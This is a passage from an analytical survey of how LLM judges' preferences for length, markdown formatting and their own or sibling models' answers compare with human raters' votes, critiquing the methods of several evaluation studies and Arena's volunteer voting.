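Corrections for length predate this comparison. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues found that this judge strongly preferred longer answers. They introduced length-controlled win rates, which estimate how often a model would win if both answers were equally long. Arena's style control made a similar adjustment to human votes by adding length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model. Both methods estimate which model would win if the answers looked alike, but neither shows whether a judge favors longer answers more than people do. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections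 should be relative to human preferences, not absolute.

Mikhailov and colleagues found that, averaged over languages and criteria, LLM judges picked the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and human annotators in 60.2%, with ties counted as half. People therefore share most of the judges' preference for length. Ten of the twelve judges favoured longer answers more than people did, by as much as 11.3 points for GPT-4o mini but only 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

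The average conceals large differences between languages. The next table covers only overall quality, which is the verdict most like an ordinary preference label.

| Language | People pick the longer answer | Judges pick the longer answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 58.4% | 71.8% | +13.4 |
| Norwegian | 58.3% | 67.8% | +9.5 |
| Urdu | 68.5% | 75.8% | +7.3 |
| English | 60.9% | 67.6% | +6.7 |
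| Yoruba | 63.9% | 62.8% | −1.1 |
| Hindi | 86.7% | 80.3% | −6.4 |
| French | 78.0% | 71.1% | −6.9 |

The judges picked the longer answer most often in Hindi, but the Hindi annotators picked it even more often. Without the human comparison, Hindi would look like the judges' worst case of length bias. The judges' rates also vary less across languages than the annotators' do, from 63% to 80% compared with 58% to 87%, as if the judges applied much the same preference in every language.

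This doesn't mean that Hindi speakers like long answers and Spanish speakers don't. The seven languages had only 15 annotators in total, who compared answers to about 20 requests per language outside English, so one or two people's tastes could be setting the baseline for a whole language. The French annotators called 95.1% of naturalness comparisons a tie, while the Hindi annotators called 2.5% a tie. The models that wrote the answers also differed between English and the other languages. Some of the negative figures may come from weak judges. Three small models often gave unusable verdicts, and without them the average differences for Hindi and Yoruba across all five criteria are about zero.

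Ties make the overall average hard to interpret. About half of the annotators' judgments were ties, mostly on safety and truthfulness, and the judges called far fewer. Because ties count as half-wins here, that difference could produce the judges' average lead of 4.7 points even if the judges favored length no more than the annotators did.

The comparison on overall quality is more reliable, because only 13.8% of those judgments were ties. Even so, dropping the ties would raise people's average share from 67.8% to about 71%, level with the judges' current 71.0%, which would also rise, but by less. The difference would disappear in Urdu, where a third of the judgments were ties, the highest rate in any language. The differences in Spanish and Norwegian are more robust. Even if ties had been as common there as in Urdu, dropping them would put people at about 63%, still well below the judges.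 These results are evidence of length bias in some of the data, but they don't support one general figure for LLM judges.

Mikhailov and colleagues also found that when annotators called a tie and judges did not, the judges picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time on average, from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. In a training dataset, a judge like this would record a win for the longer answer in many pairs where a person saw no difference. How much of this is bias depends on which answers the annotators would have picked if they had to choose. If they had picked the longer answer 60% of the time, the judges' excess would be about 9 points, rather than the 19 points measured against an even split. Asking annotators for a forced choice after each tie would have measured their preference.

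The difference between judges and people also depends on how unequal the lengths are. On overall quality, judges and people chose the longer answer equally often when the lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, judges chose the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did. A study whose pairs are all of similar length could easily miss the bias.

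Calculating the correlation between length and a judge's verdicts takes much less work than collecting a human baseline, and Norman and colleagues report a correlation near zero in their audit. Without a human baseline, a correlation near zero doesn't show that the judges were unbiased, and opposite biases can cancel in an average. In the French part of *PRIMEAPE*, judges picked the longer answer 10.5 percentage points less often than people did for relevance and 14.7 points more often for truthfulness.

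The correlation is still useful for comparing judges. When two judges see the same pairs, the weight people give to length is the same for both, so a difference between their correlations suggests a difference in bias, provided the judges are about equally noisy. The comparison shows which judge favours length more, but not which is closer to people. A developer can also conclude from a value near zero that longer answers didn't win on those benchmarks just by being longer.

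The main weakness of natural pairs is that many features vary together. A longer answer may also come from a stronger model that formats its answers differently. In an extreme example, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares stories by reasoning models, which work through a task before answering, with stories by models that don't. An LLM judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, while people preferred it 55.2% of the time, though individual readers differed widely.

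A gap of 43 points leaves little doubt that the judge differs from people, but the cause is less clear. The paper finds that the preference is partly associated with surface style. The two kinds of story may also differ in plot, imagery and structure, and a regression would have to include these differences as variables to separate their effects from that of style.

### Rewriting an answer

Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature by changing it themselves. They make an answer longer or more confident, or put it in bullets, and see whether the verdict changes. In an early test, Zheng and colleagues used 23 MT-Bench answers that contained lists. GPT-4 rephrased each list without adding information, and the researchers inserted the new list in front of the old one. Two of the three judges preferred the padded answer to the original in 91% of cases, and the third, GPT-4, did so in 9%.

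A test that repeats a list within an answer needs no human baseline, because hardly anyone wants to read the same list twice. Few rewrites are this easy to interpret. If a rewrite changes the quality of the answer, a change in the judge's verdict may be correct rather than a sign of bias.

Soumik's length pairs show how easily a measurement of length bias can go wrong. For 50 questions, a model expanded a short answer, from 64 words to 178 on average, and the judges compared the two versions. In 16 of the pairs, though, the "expansion" was shorter than the original. The first version of the paper still counted every vote for the expansion as a vote for length, and reported that all five judges preferred shorter answers. The revision counted votes by actual length, and three of the judges then appeared to prefer longer answers.

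| Judge | Preference for length, first version | Preference for length, revision | Implied preference on the 34 real expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.20 | +0.44 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.24 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.36 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
| GPT-4o | −0.24 | −0.04 | −0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.76 | −0.12 | −0.65 |

The last column follows from the other two if the judges' verdicts did not change between versions. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's revised score, the longer answer leads the shorter one by 20 votes across 50 pairs. In the first score, which counted the 16 failed expansions backwards, it trails by 12. Both results are possible only if the longer answer won all 16 failed pairs and led by 4 votes in the other 34. The same calculation shows the longer answer winning all 16 failed pairs with Llama and Claude too.

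A likely explanation is that the failed expansions were poor answers, perhaps cut off or missing something, and the judges were right to reject them. If so, the revised scores mostly measure how the judges treated faulty rewrites. On the real expansions, only Claude had a strong preference, and it was for the shorter answer. Soumik showed the style pairs in both orders but always showed the expansion before the shorter answer, and no people voted on these expansion pairs.

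Soumik added a check in which the longer answer was certainly better. A program cut 25 full answers of about 485 words to 40% of their length, and the judges chose the complete version 88–100% of the time. A judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score on this check. The result therefore doesn't by itself support the conclusion in the published abstract of *Judging the Judges* that length alone can't explain the judges' preferences on the expanded answers. The check can distinguish a preference for complete answers from a preference for long ones only if the judge also rejects padding. In the revised scores, only Claude and, barely, GPT-4o do so.

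Length bias depends on the prompt as well as the model. When the judges had to reason step by step before choosing, GPT-4o's revised length score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. Findings from one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

The markdown pairs are a cleaner test of presentation because the words stay nearly the same, and people voted on these pairs. Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers, in random order. Markdown won 57% of their 60 votes, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs. A third person chose the first answer every time, and Soumik excluded those votes. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

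Soumik puts Llama's bias toward markdown at 17 points, the smallest among the four judges that favored markdown more than people did. That figure counts Llama's ties as votes against markdown. Llama chose prose on only 3% of the pairs and called a tie on every other pair where it didn't choose markdown. If each tie counts as half a vote for markdown, Llama's markdown share is 85% and its gap with people is 28 points, about the same as Claude's. GPT-4o's share is then 57%, the same as the two people's.

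Two readers, one of them the author, are too few to show how much people in general like markdown. Soumik gives a margin of error of 13 points either way, which ignores the differences between readers. Still, Gemini's 97% is far outside that range. Some judges seem to have a real format bias towards markdown, and the few human votes support that conclusion better than any number of further verdicts from judges could.

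The bias also varied with the subject. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown every time for maths questions, but markdown led by only 0.25 in creative writing. With GPT-4o as the judge, markdown led by 0.35 in maths and prose led by 0.45 in creative writing. Each figure is based on 20 verdicts. People probably also find headings and lists more useful in a technical answer than in a story. The human check covered 30 pairs, which is too few to show whether the judges overvalue markdown equally in both subjects.

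Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used rewriting on a larger scale. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve features, including length, citations, attractive formatting, confident wording, flattery, emotional tone and cues to gender or race. For each feature, they sampled 500 pairs with human preference labels and added the feature. In the paper's examples, they add it to a wrong answer. The false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 is given an invented reference work, a bold heading, the word "undoubtedly" or an excited tone. A judge that switches to the altered answer has plainly made a mistake, even if people like citations or confident wording.

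To separate bias from lack of ability, Zhou and colleagues count only pairs that the judge got right before the change. They criticise *Justice or Prejudice?* for checking only whether a verdict stays the same, since a judge can be wrong both times. Across 18 judges, seven of them trained to output a score instead of a written verdict, they found substantial biases that differed widely between models.

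When a test starts from pairs the judge got right, a noisy judge will reverse some of its verdicts even if the text hasn't changed. Suppose a judge has an 80% chance of picking the right answer each time it sees a pair. It will get 20% of the pairs it first got right wrong on a second run. A flip rate is therefore informative only when compared with the flip rate for unchanged pairs. Counting flips towards the rewritten answer separately from flips away from it also helps, because noise produces flips in both directions while a bias produces them mostly in one.

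To make sure that the better answer stayed better, Zhou and colleagues used a strong model as a verifier and removed pairs on which the rewrite reversed the verifier's preference. This catches large changes in quality but misses smaller ones that don't reverse the preference. If the verifier shares the judges' bias toward confident prose, it will also remove the pairs on which confident wording changed the verdict, and the benchmark will understate that bias.

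Collecting human votes on both versions solves most of these problems, because the rewrite then doesn't have to preserve quality perfectly. But this is expensive, so most rewriting studies measure only the judge.

Human raters have weaknesses too, which a study can test for by setting the quality of the answers in advance. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce legal documents at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience judged that the differences resembled those in junior lawyers' work. Practising attorneys then compared the documents in pairs and picked the one meant to be better about 67% of the time. When they instead scored documents against a list of criteria, the scores ordered the pairs correctly only 54% of the time, and scoring took more than twice as long.

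When the order of quality is known, a length-inversion test can use pairs in which the weaker document is longer. If attorneys pick the better document less often in these pairs than in pairs of equal length, length is biasing their choices. Giving the same pairs to an LLM judge would show whether length biases it more. The result would depend on the intended order being right, and the 67% figure leaves room for attorneys to disagree with that order for reasons other than length.

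### Searching the disagreements

Rewriting can only test features that someone has thought of. Researchers tend to base their lists of possible biases on earlier lists, and a judge may have a bias that isn't on any of them. Another approach is to take the pairs on which people and judges disagree and look for features that the judges' choices share.

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, does this in two steps with a framework called HuB-J. It first searches disagreements between people and judges for interpretable features. It then takes pairs on which they agree, rewrites the answers to change one of those features, and records how often the judge's verdict reverses. Starting from agreement is sensible because people agreed with the judge's original verdict.

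EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a search that drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between people and models from five public datasets. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 28.6% of verdicts on average. The other features had smaller effects: 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after list rewrites and 36.6% in a separate test that changed the length of answers.

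Biases towards lists and length were easy to expect, but catalogues of bias don't usually include a focus on implementation. People may also value that focus, since someone who asks how to set up a website probably wants concrete steps. The disagreements suggest that judges favour such features more than people do, but the reversal rates measure only how the judges respond. The judges' average reversal rate of 28.6% after list rewrites would be a modest bias if people reversed 20% of their own verdicts after the same rewrites, but a serious one if people reversed only 2%.

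Disagreements can also suggest a bias that isn't there. Suppose people choose the answer with more jargon in 400 of 1,000 pairs, and a judge gives the same verdicts except for a random 20%, which it reverses. It will switch to the jargon-heavy answer in 120 pairs and away from it in 80. Someone who looked only at these 200 disagreements would see that the judge chose the jargon-heavy answer in 60% of them, and might report a bias towards jargon. But the imbalance comes from random errors, which move more verdicts towards the kind of answer people choose less often.

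HuB-J's second step offers some protection, since a judge that doesn't favour jargon should not consistently shift towards answers when jargon is added to them. Checking this again requires the direction of the reversals as well as their number. Testing many features also produces false positives. If researchers test 100 irrelevant features at the usual 5% threshold, about five will look significant by chance, so they need to confirm any features they find on a fresh set of pairs.

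Some mistakes in human votes aren't random, and these cause more trouble than random ones. If voters skim long answers, a search may wrongly flag the judge as sensitive to length when it only evaluated those answers more carefully. Collecting several votes on each mismatch, some of them from people with time to read closely, would help distinguish length bias in the judge from careless voting.

*BiasScope* (2026) uses no human votes. It has a language model look for potential biases and tests them on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is correct. This is cheaper and can cover many judges, and a feature that leads a judge to choose wrong answers is a problem whatever people think of it. But the method doesn't show whether people would make the same mistake. It also suits questions with a correct answer better than requests for advice or stories, where most issues of length and tone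 arise. And the model that proposes the biases may miss those it has itself.

The choice of baseline also affects corrections. The Microsoft and Yonsei team fitted a regression that subtracts the estimated effect of each feature from a judge's verdicts, without retraining the judge. EconoTimes reports that it corrected about 31.8% of the shifts caused by bias. Removing all of the shifts would bring the judge's verdicts in line with people's only if people were indifferent to the same features.

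## Preference for a judge's own outputs and errors that judges share

Some of a judge's biases may depend on who wrote an answer. If a model favours its own answers when it judges them against others, it raises its own place on a leaderboard and its mistakes enter training data as good examples. Researchers call this self-preference, or family preference when the judge favours other models from the same developer. The usual remedy is to combine judges from several developers, but that only helps if the judges make different errors.

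### Why a judge's vote for itself proves little

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had pairs of models compare their answers to the same requests. Llama 3.1 8B picked its own answer over Gemma 2 9B's 61% of the time, while Gemma picked its own 66% of the time on the same pairs. At least one model overrated itself, but these rates alone don't show which, because a model that wrote the better answer 61% of the time should pick itself 61% of the time.

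A judge can also favour its own answers without recognising them. A forum post on *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* gives the example of one model marking another's answer to a multiple-choice question. To mark it, the judge in effect has to answer the question itself. If both are copies of the same model, the judge will probably reach the same answer, right or wrong, and mark it correct.

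Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in the paper behind the post, argue that recognition matters too. When they fine-tuned models, self-preference rose linearly with a model's ability to recognise its own text. If recognition were the only cause, disguising the author would remove the bias. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but it returned when they removed the differences in style more thoroughly. They suggest that models recognise their own answers by meaning as well as by wording. The bias could also have returned because the models simply agreed with the content, or because clumsy synonyms had made the answers slightly worse until a fuller rewrite repaired them.

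Both mechanisms bias the labels if they make the judge pick its own answers more often than people pick those same answers. To measure this bias, a study has to separate the judge's preference for its own answers from the quality of those answers, and researchers have tried four ways to do this.

### Human votes on the same pairs

The most direct control is to have people judge the same answers. Arena (2026) did this in September with twelve judges and 1,460 English battles, and reports that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. The increase is relative, so if people picked a model's answers 40% of the time, a judge with the average bias would pick them 68% of the time. According to Han and Kim, most of the twelve judges also favoured answers from sibling models.

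This comparison assumes that the votes are a suitable standard. It also can't separate a preference for an author from a preference for that author's style. A judge that writes long answers and likes them more than people do will favour its own outputs even if authorship has no effect. Either preference distorts the leaderboard, but correcting for length would fix the problem only where length is the cause.

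### Wrong answers that the judge wrote

Some tasks don't need votes because a program can check the answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models judge their own answers against those of seven other models on maths, factual questions and code. They then looked at pairs in which only one answer was correct.

When Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, picked its own solution in these maths pairs, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, it still picked that solution 86% of the time. The paper calls it legitimate for a model to prefer its own solution when that solution is right and harmful when it is wrong, and concludes that strong models favour themselves mostly because they are better. The 97% is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model that had the correct answer in 95 of 100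 such pairs would be right 95% of the time if it always picked itself, without reading either solution.

The 86% is also ambiguous, because it measures self-preference only if the judge would have rejected the same mistake from another model. A judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which solution is right.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added the missing control in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* On questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's, they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that had also lost to that competitor. If the judge simply cannot tell which answer is better, it should pick the replacement about as often as its own answer. The table gives the average probability that the judge assigned to its own inferior answer and how far this exceeded the probability for the replacement.

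| Judge and task | Own inferior answer | Excess over another model's (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, maths | 54% | +20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 33% | −5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65% | +23 |
| Gemma 2 27B, factual questions | 43% | +1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | −23 |

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The last row repeats an experiment by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. GPT-4 was more likely to choose a worse summary written by another model than a worse one of its own.

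With the control in place, several larger models still preferred their own outputs, though some of the samples are small (20 maths questions for Qwen2.5 72B). The control also changed which remedies look useful. Chen, Wei and colleagues had found that judges made fewer harmful choices when they reasoned at length first. Under the control, step-by-step reasoning had inconsistent effects and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

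A judge's confusion still harms the preference data even when the measure of self-preference excludes it. If a judge picks wrong answers regardless of which model wrote them, its own model gains no advantage over others that make the same mistakes, but the dataset still records wins for wrong answers.

### Gold judgments

Open-ended requests have no answer key, so some studies use a third party's judgments instead. *Beyond the Surface* takes the majority verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, and subtracts the win rate they give a model from the win rate the model gives itself. When Qwen2.5 72B was compared with Llama 3.1 70B, the three outside judges gave Qwen a win rate of 54.5%, Qwen gave itself 52.3%, and Llama gave Qwen 50%. Relative to the outside judges, Qwen underrated itself and Llama overrated itself. Without the outside judges, the gap between the two models'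 verdicts would suggest that Qwen slightly preferred its own answers.

The method assumes that the outside judges' biases are small or cancel out. On a sample of requests, the judges agreed with human annotators 74% of the time and gave similar win rates. This is reassuring about averages, but any preference shared by all three judges would become part of the standard.

Here too, a judge's confusion can look like self-preference. The paper reports a self-preference of 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and only 2.1 for the 14B version, and recommends larger judges. But a judge that chooses at random picks its own output half the time. If outside judges prefer that output only 8% of the time, the judge appears to have 42 points of self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control to the same kind of request, the smallest model's excess was −0.2 points and the 14B model's was 9.2,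 which reverses the apparent effect of size.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used people as the third party and stated their assumptions more fully. Nine models answered 596 requests, three trained raters scored every answer on up to six qualities, and the same nine models scored them too. A regression then explained each judge's score:

judge's score = leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote it) + λ (if a sibling did) + error

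The leniency term allows for judges that score every model generously, and β for judges that spread their scores more or less widely than people do. Self-preference is γ and family preference is λ. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models in their own families. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than their quality warranted. The effects were small, but an effect of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 would be about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

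The main assumption is that people and judges share every bias except self-preference. If a judge favors long answers more than people do but writes short ones, the two biases could offset each other. Adding length to the regression hardly changed the results, which makes this problem unlikely.

The human scores also have to be accurate enough to control for quality. Krippendorff's alpha between the raters averaged only 0.28, which implies a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of three ratings. Little more than half of a real quality advantage would then count as quality in the regression, and the rest would appear as self-preference. A model whose answers were truly better by 0.04 would seem to favour itself by nearly 0.02. Strong models would appear to overrate themselves and weak ones to underrate themselves, which resembles the published pattern.

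Two checks suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The estimates stayed similar when Spiliopoulou and colleagues used the scores of unrelated LLM judges as the standard, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still favoured their own answers after the researchers removed those of the weakest models.

### Pairs matched for quality

A fourth approach tries to remove differences in quality before the judge sees the answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 models' answers to 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones, with each pair shown in both orders.

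The study has each judge compare a pair of answers twice, counts how often it picks its own answer both times, and subtracts a baseline measured on pairs that two other models wrote. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% against a baseline of 42%. Eight judges significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers, which suggests that self-preference is not a general property of LLM judges.

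The matching depends on two scoring models, whose scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average. That is more than twice the gap that counts as negligible in the study, so in many of the pairs matched as equal, one answer may have been better than the other. Three experts who grouped the hardest cases by quality agreed with the matching on 80% of pairs.

The baseline has a different flaw. It mostly measures how often a judge sticks to its verdict when the order changes, so subtracting it does not remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. A judge that always picks the longer answer would have a baseline of 50%, because in a pair by two other models, the answer that the study tracks is the longer one half the time. If the judge's own answers were always longer than the rest, it would pick them 100% of the time and appear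 to have 50 points of self-preference. LongCat's result may therefore come from a general preference for a style that it also writes in. A better baseline would be how often other judges pick LongCat's answers on the same pairs.

A self-preference score near zero can also mislead. Llama 3.2 3B had almost no measured self-preference, but it picked the same answer in both orders for only about 1% of pairs, so the test had little chance of detecting any.

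### Five judges on the same 4,000 votes

Han and Kim's study has both human votes and verdicts from five LLM judges on the same pairs of answers. The judges came from three developers, and the pairs came from 4,000 Arena battles between nine systems, which met in 33 different pairings. The systems date from 2025 and are older than most of the judges. No judge saw its own answers, so any favouritism towards a developer is family preference.

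People's votes clearly favoured one system in 23 of the 33 pairings. The last column shows how often a judge reached a clear conclusion on those 23 and how often it named the same winner.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Tau with voters' ranking | Conclusions matching the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 17 of 19 |
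| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of all five | 0.27 | 0.78 | 20 of 21 |

Han and Kim had predicted that judges would disagree with people on single verdicts but rank the systems much as people did, with a median tau above 0.8. The median was 0.67, so the prediction failed. The kappas look especially low partly because the sample leaves out battles that voters called ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a disagreement.

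The two large Claude models matched the voters less well than the cheaper Haiku and Flash-Lite did. The large models may weigh correctness more heavily than casual visitors do, but the study didn't test this. With only nine systems, the rankings can't show whether a judge's errors are random or systematic, because random errors at the observed rate could have produced each judge's tau.

The judges' preferences for particular developers are more informative. The next table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the share of wins each judge gave a developer's systems and the share voters gave them. Ties count as half-wins. The bottom row is the plain average of the five judges.

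| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Average | +4.1 | +6.8 | +2.7 | −12.2 | −12.0 |

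The Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite judges favoured their own developers' systems. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, disfavoured Anthropic's systems, and OpenAI's Luna favoured them more than any other judge did.

Comparing judges helps to separate a judge's preference for its own developer from a general preference for certain kinds of answers. Han and Kim measure own-provider preference by taking a judge's figure for its own developer and subtracting its average for the other developers. This gives 19 points for Flash-Lite and Google. The same calculation gives 15 points for Haiku and Google, even though Haiku is not a Google model. Most of Flash-Lite's apparent own-provider preference is therefore probably a general preference for the way Google's systems answer, which Haiku shares.

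A judge can also be related to the model it grades in ways less visible than a shared brand. Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that judges favour "student" models related to them, for example through training data that the judge or its model family generated. A developer who uses one model both to write training examples and to grade the model trained on them may therefore see progress that human evaluators wouldn't.

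### What a second judge adds

Someone without human labels can check a conclusion by testing it again with a judge from another developer. Han and Kim tried this with the three cheaper judges. On average, a single judge's clear conclusions matched the voters' 80% of the time, while conclusions that two judges shared matched 90%.

All of that gain came from filtering out Luna's errors. Only 7 of Luna's 14 conclusions were right, but 7 of the 8 that Haiku also reached were right. But Haiku and Luna together reached a conclusion on only 8 of the 23 pairings, while Haiku alone had reached one on all 23. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite brought no gain, because they agreed on all 23 pairings and were wrong about the same one.

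A user who sees two judges agree can't tell which of these situations applies. Collecting more verdicts doesn't solve the problem either. In repeated samples of up to 100 battles, Luna failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably in 16 of the 23 pairings. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 battles to reproduce it reliably in 22 of the pairings, often fewer than were needed with human votes. A small set of human labels, enough to show which judge suits the task, would have been more useful than thousands of extra verdicts from Luna.

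The replication result depends heavily on Luna, which ran with reasoning switched off. Han and Kim can't say whether the model or the setting explains its poor agreement. Haiku also ran without reasoning and did well, so the setting alone doesn't explain it, though some models may rely on reasoning more than others. They had also registered a sixth judge, an open model, but dropped it for practical reasons after seeing some of the results.

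### How much a panel is worth

Combining judges works well when their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is then right about 90% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Real panels lie somewhere in between. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, averaging their scores reduces noise as much as

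n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

independent judges would. Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found strongly correlated errors on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel, according to Han and Kim. By the formula, nine judges are worth two if the correlation is about 0.44. Adding more barely helps. With the same correlation, even a hundred judges would be worth only 2.3.

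Han and Kim's panel has the same limit. The majority vote of its five judges ranked the systems less accurately than Haiku or Flash-Lite did alone, because averaging doesn't remove biases that the judges share. In the bottom row of the table of developers, the averages for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are within 7 points of the voters, since the judges' biases differ and partly cancel. All five judges undervalue the Mistral and Alibaba systems, so averaging leaves a bias of 12 points against each.

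Those were also the only two developers without a judge on the panel, which might suggest family preference. But each had just one system in the study, and voters may have liked something about those two systems that no judge did. Adding a Mistral judge would help distinguish these explanations.

CARE, a method for combining judges' scores, drops the assumption of independent errors and models their shared causes. It treats agreement between judges as coming from two sources, the quality of the answer and hidden features that several judges respond to. In its simplest form, the model for judge i is

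scoreᵢ = aᵢ·q + bᵢ·c + noiseᵢ

where q is quality, c is a shared influence such as length, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the judge's weights on each. A majority vote treats all agreement as evidence of quality. If the judges' weights differ enough, a statistical model can detect that two causes are at work and give less credit to agreement that comes from c.

The judges' scores alone may not be enough to separate quality from a bias the judges share. Suppose every judge gives quality (q) a weight of 1 and length (c) a weight of 0.5. Their scores then vary together exactly as they would if q + 0.5·c were a single cause, so no analysis of the scores can separate quality from length. Even when the model finds two causes, we need either an assumption about the judges or human labels on some of the answers to establish which one is quality.

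### One vote or several

Human labels can expose a shared bias only if researchers can tell the bias apart from an unusual vote. The judges Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 of Han and Kim's battles, and in 15.8% of these all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements were independent, this would have happened in 3.5% of them.

Voters alone could produce this excess, even if the judges shared no bias. Suppose that one voter in four picks the answer that most people would reject, and that each judge does so 15% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge then disagrees with the voter on about a third of battles. All three disagree with the voter on 15.6%, while multiplying their separate disagreement rates gives only 3.4%. These figures almost match the published ones. The gap arises because all three judges usually disagree with a voter who makes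 an unusual choice.

Han and Kim cautiously call the result co-occurring disagreement. They note that the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about the 23 pairings, where the noise in single votes averages out. Joint disagreement was also rarer when voters had a clear favourite. Both observations suggest that unusual votes explain a good part of the joint disagreement.

Arena's analysis raises the same question more sharply. Its twelve judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voters, and when all twelve picked the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. Two very different situations could produce that figure. It might be that 60.6% of people prefer the judges' choice in every such battle, so the judges always side with the majority. Or people might split 80 to 20 in every such battle, with all twelve judges picking the less popular answer in about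 a third of them.

| | Judges always side with the majority | Judges share errors on a third of battles |
|---|---|---|
| One voter agrees with the judges | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Two voters agree with each other | 52% | 68% |
| At least four of five voters oppose the judges | 8% | 24% |

With one vote per battle, we can observe only the first row, which is the same in both situations. A second voter is enough to tell them apart, because people who mostly agree with each other but not with the judges are unlikely to be voting at random. Five votes also help locate the errors. In the second situation, a single vote against the judges reflects a shared error only 66% of the time; otherwise the voter holds a minority view. When at least four of five voters oppose the judges, the judges share an error 98% of the time. These are the pairs to search for a common cause, such as length or a developer's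 style.

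## Choosing and recruiting human raters

Human raters can be visitors to a site like Arena, paid crowd workers, trained annotators or subject experts. These groups differ in what they notice, what they cost and why they take part, and whether an LLM judge looks biased may depend on which group's votes it is compared with.

### Volunteers on Arena

Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own requests, so they know what they wanted. In 2023 the site neither paid them nor asked them to register, according to Zheng and colleagues. People come for free access to the models and get no reward for voting carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, point out that no study had described how a typical visitor behaves or why. *GameArena* (2024) reports that only 45% of 100 people recruited to try Arena enjoyed voting, though actual volunteers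 presumably enjoy it more.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of careless votes by treating 55,000 Arena votes as correct and replacing 10% of them with random ones. Two of the three models they tracked moved five places in a ranking of 64 models, and the third did not move. Nobody knows whether the real share of careless votes is close to 10%.

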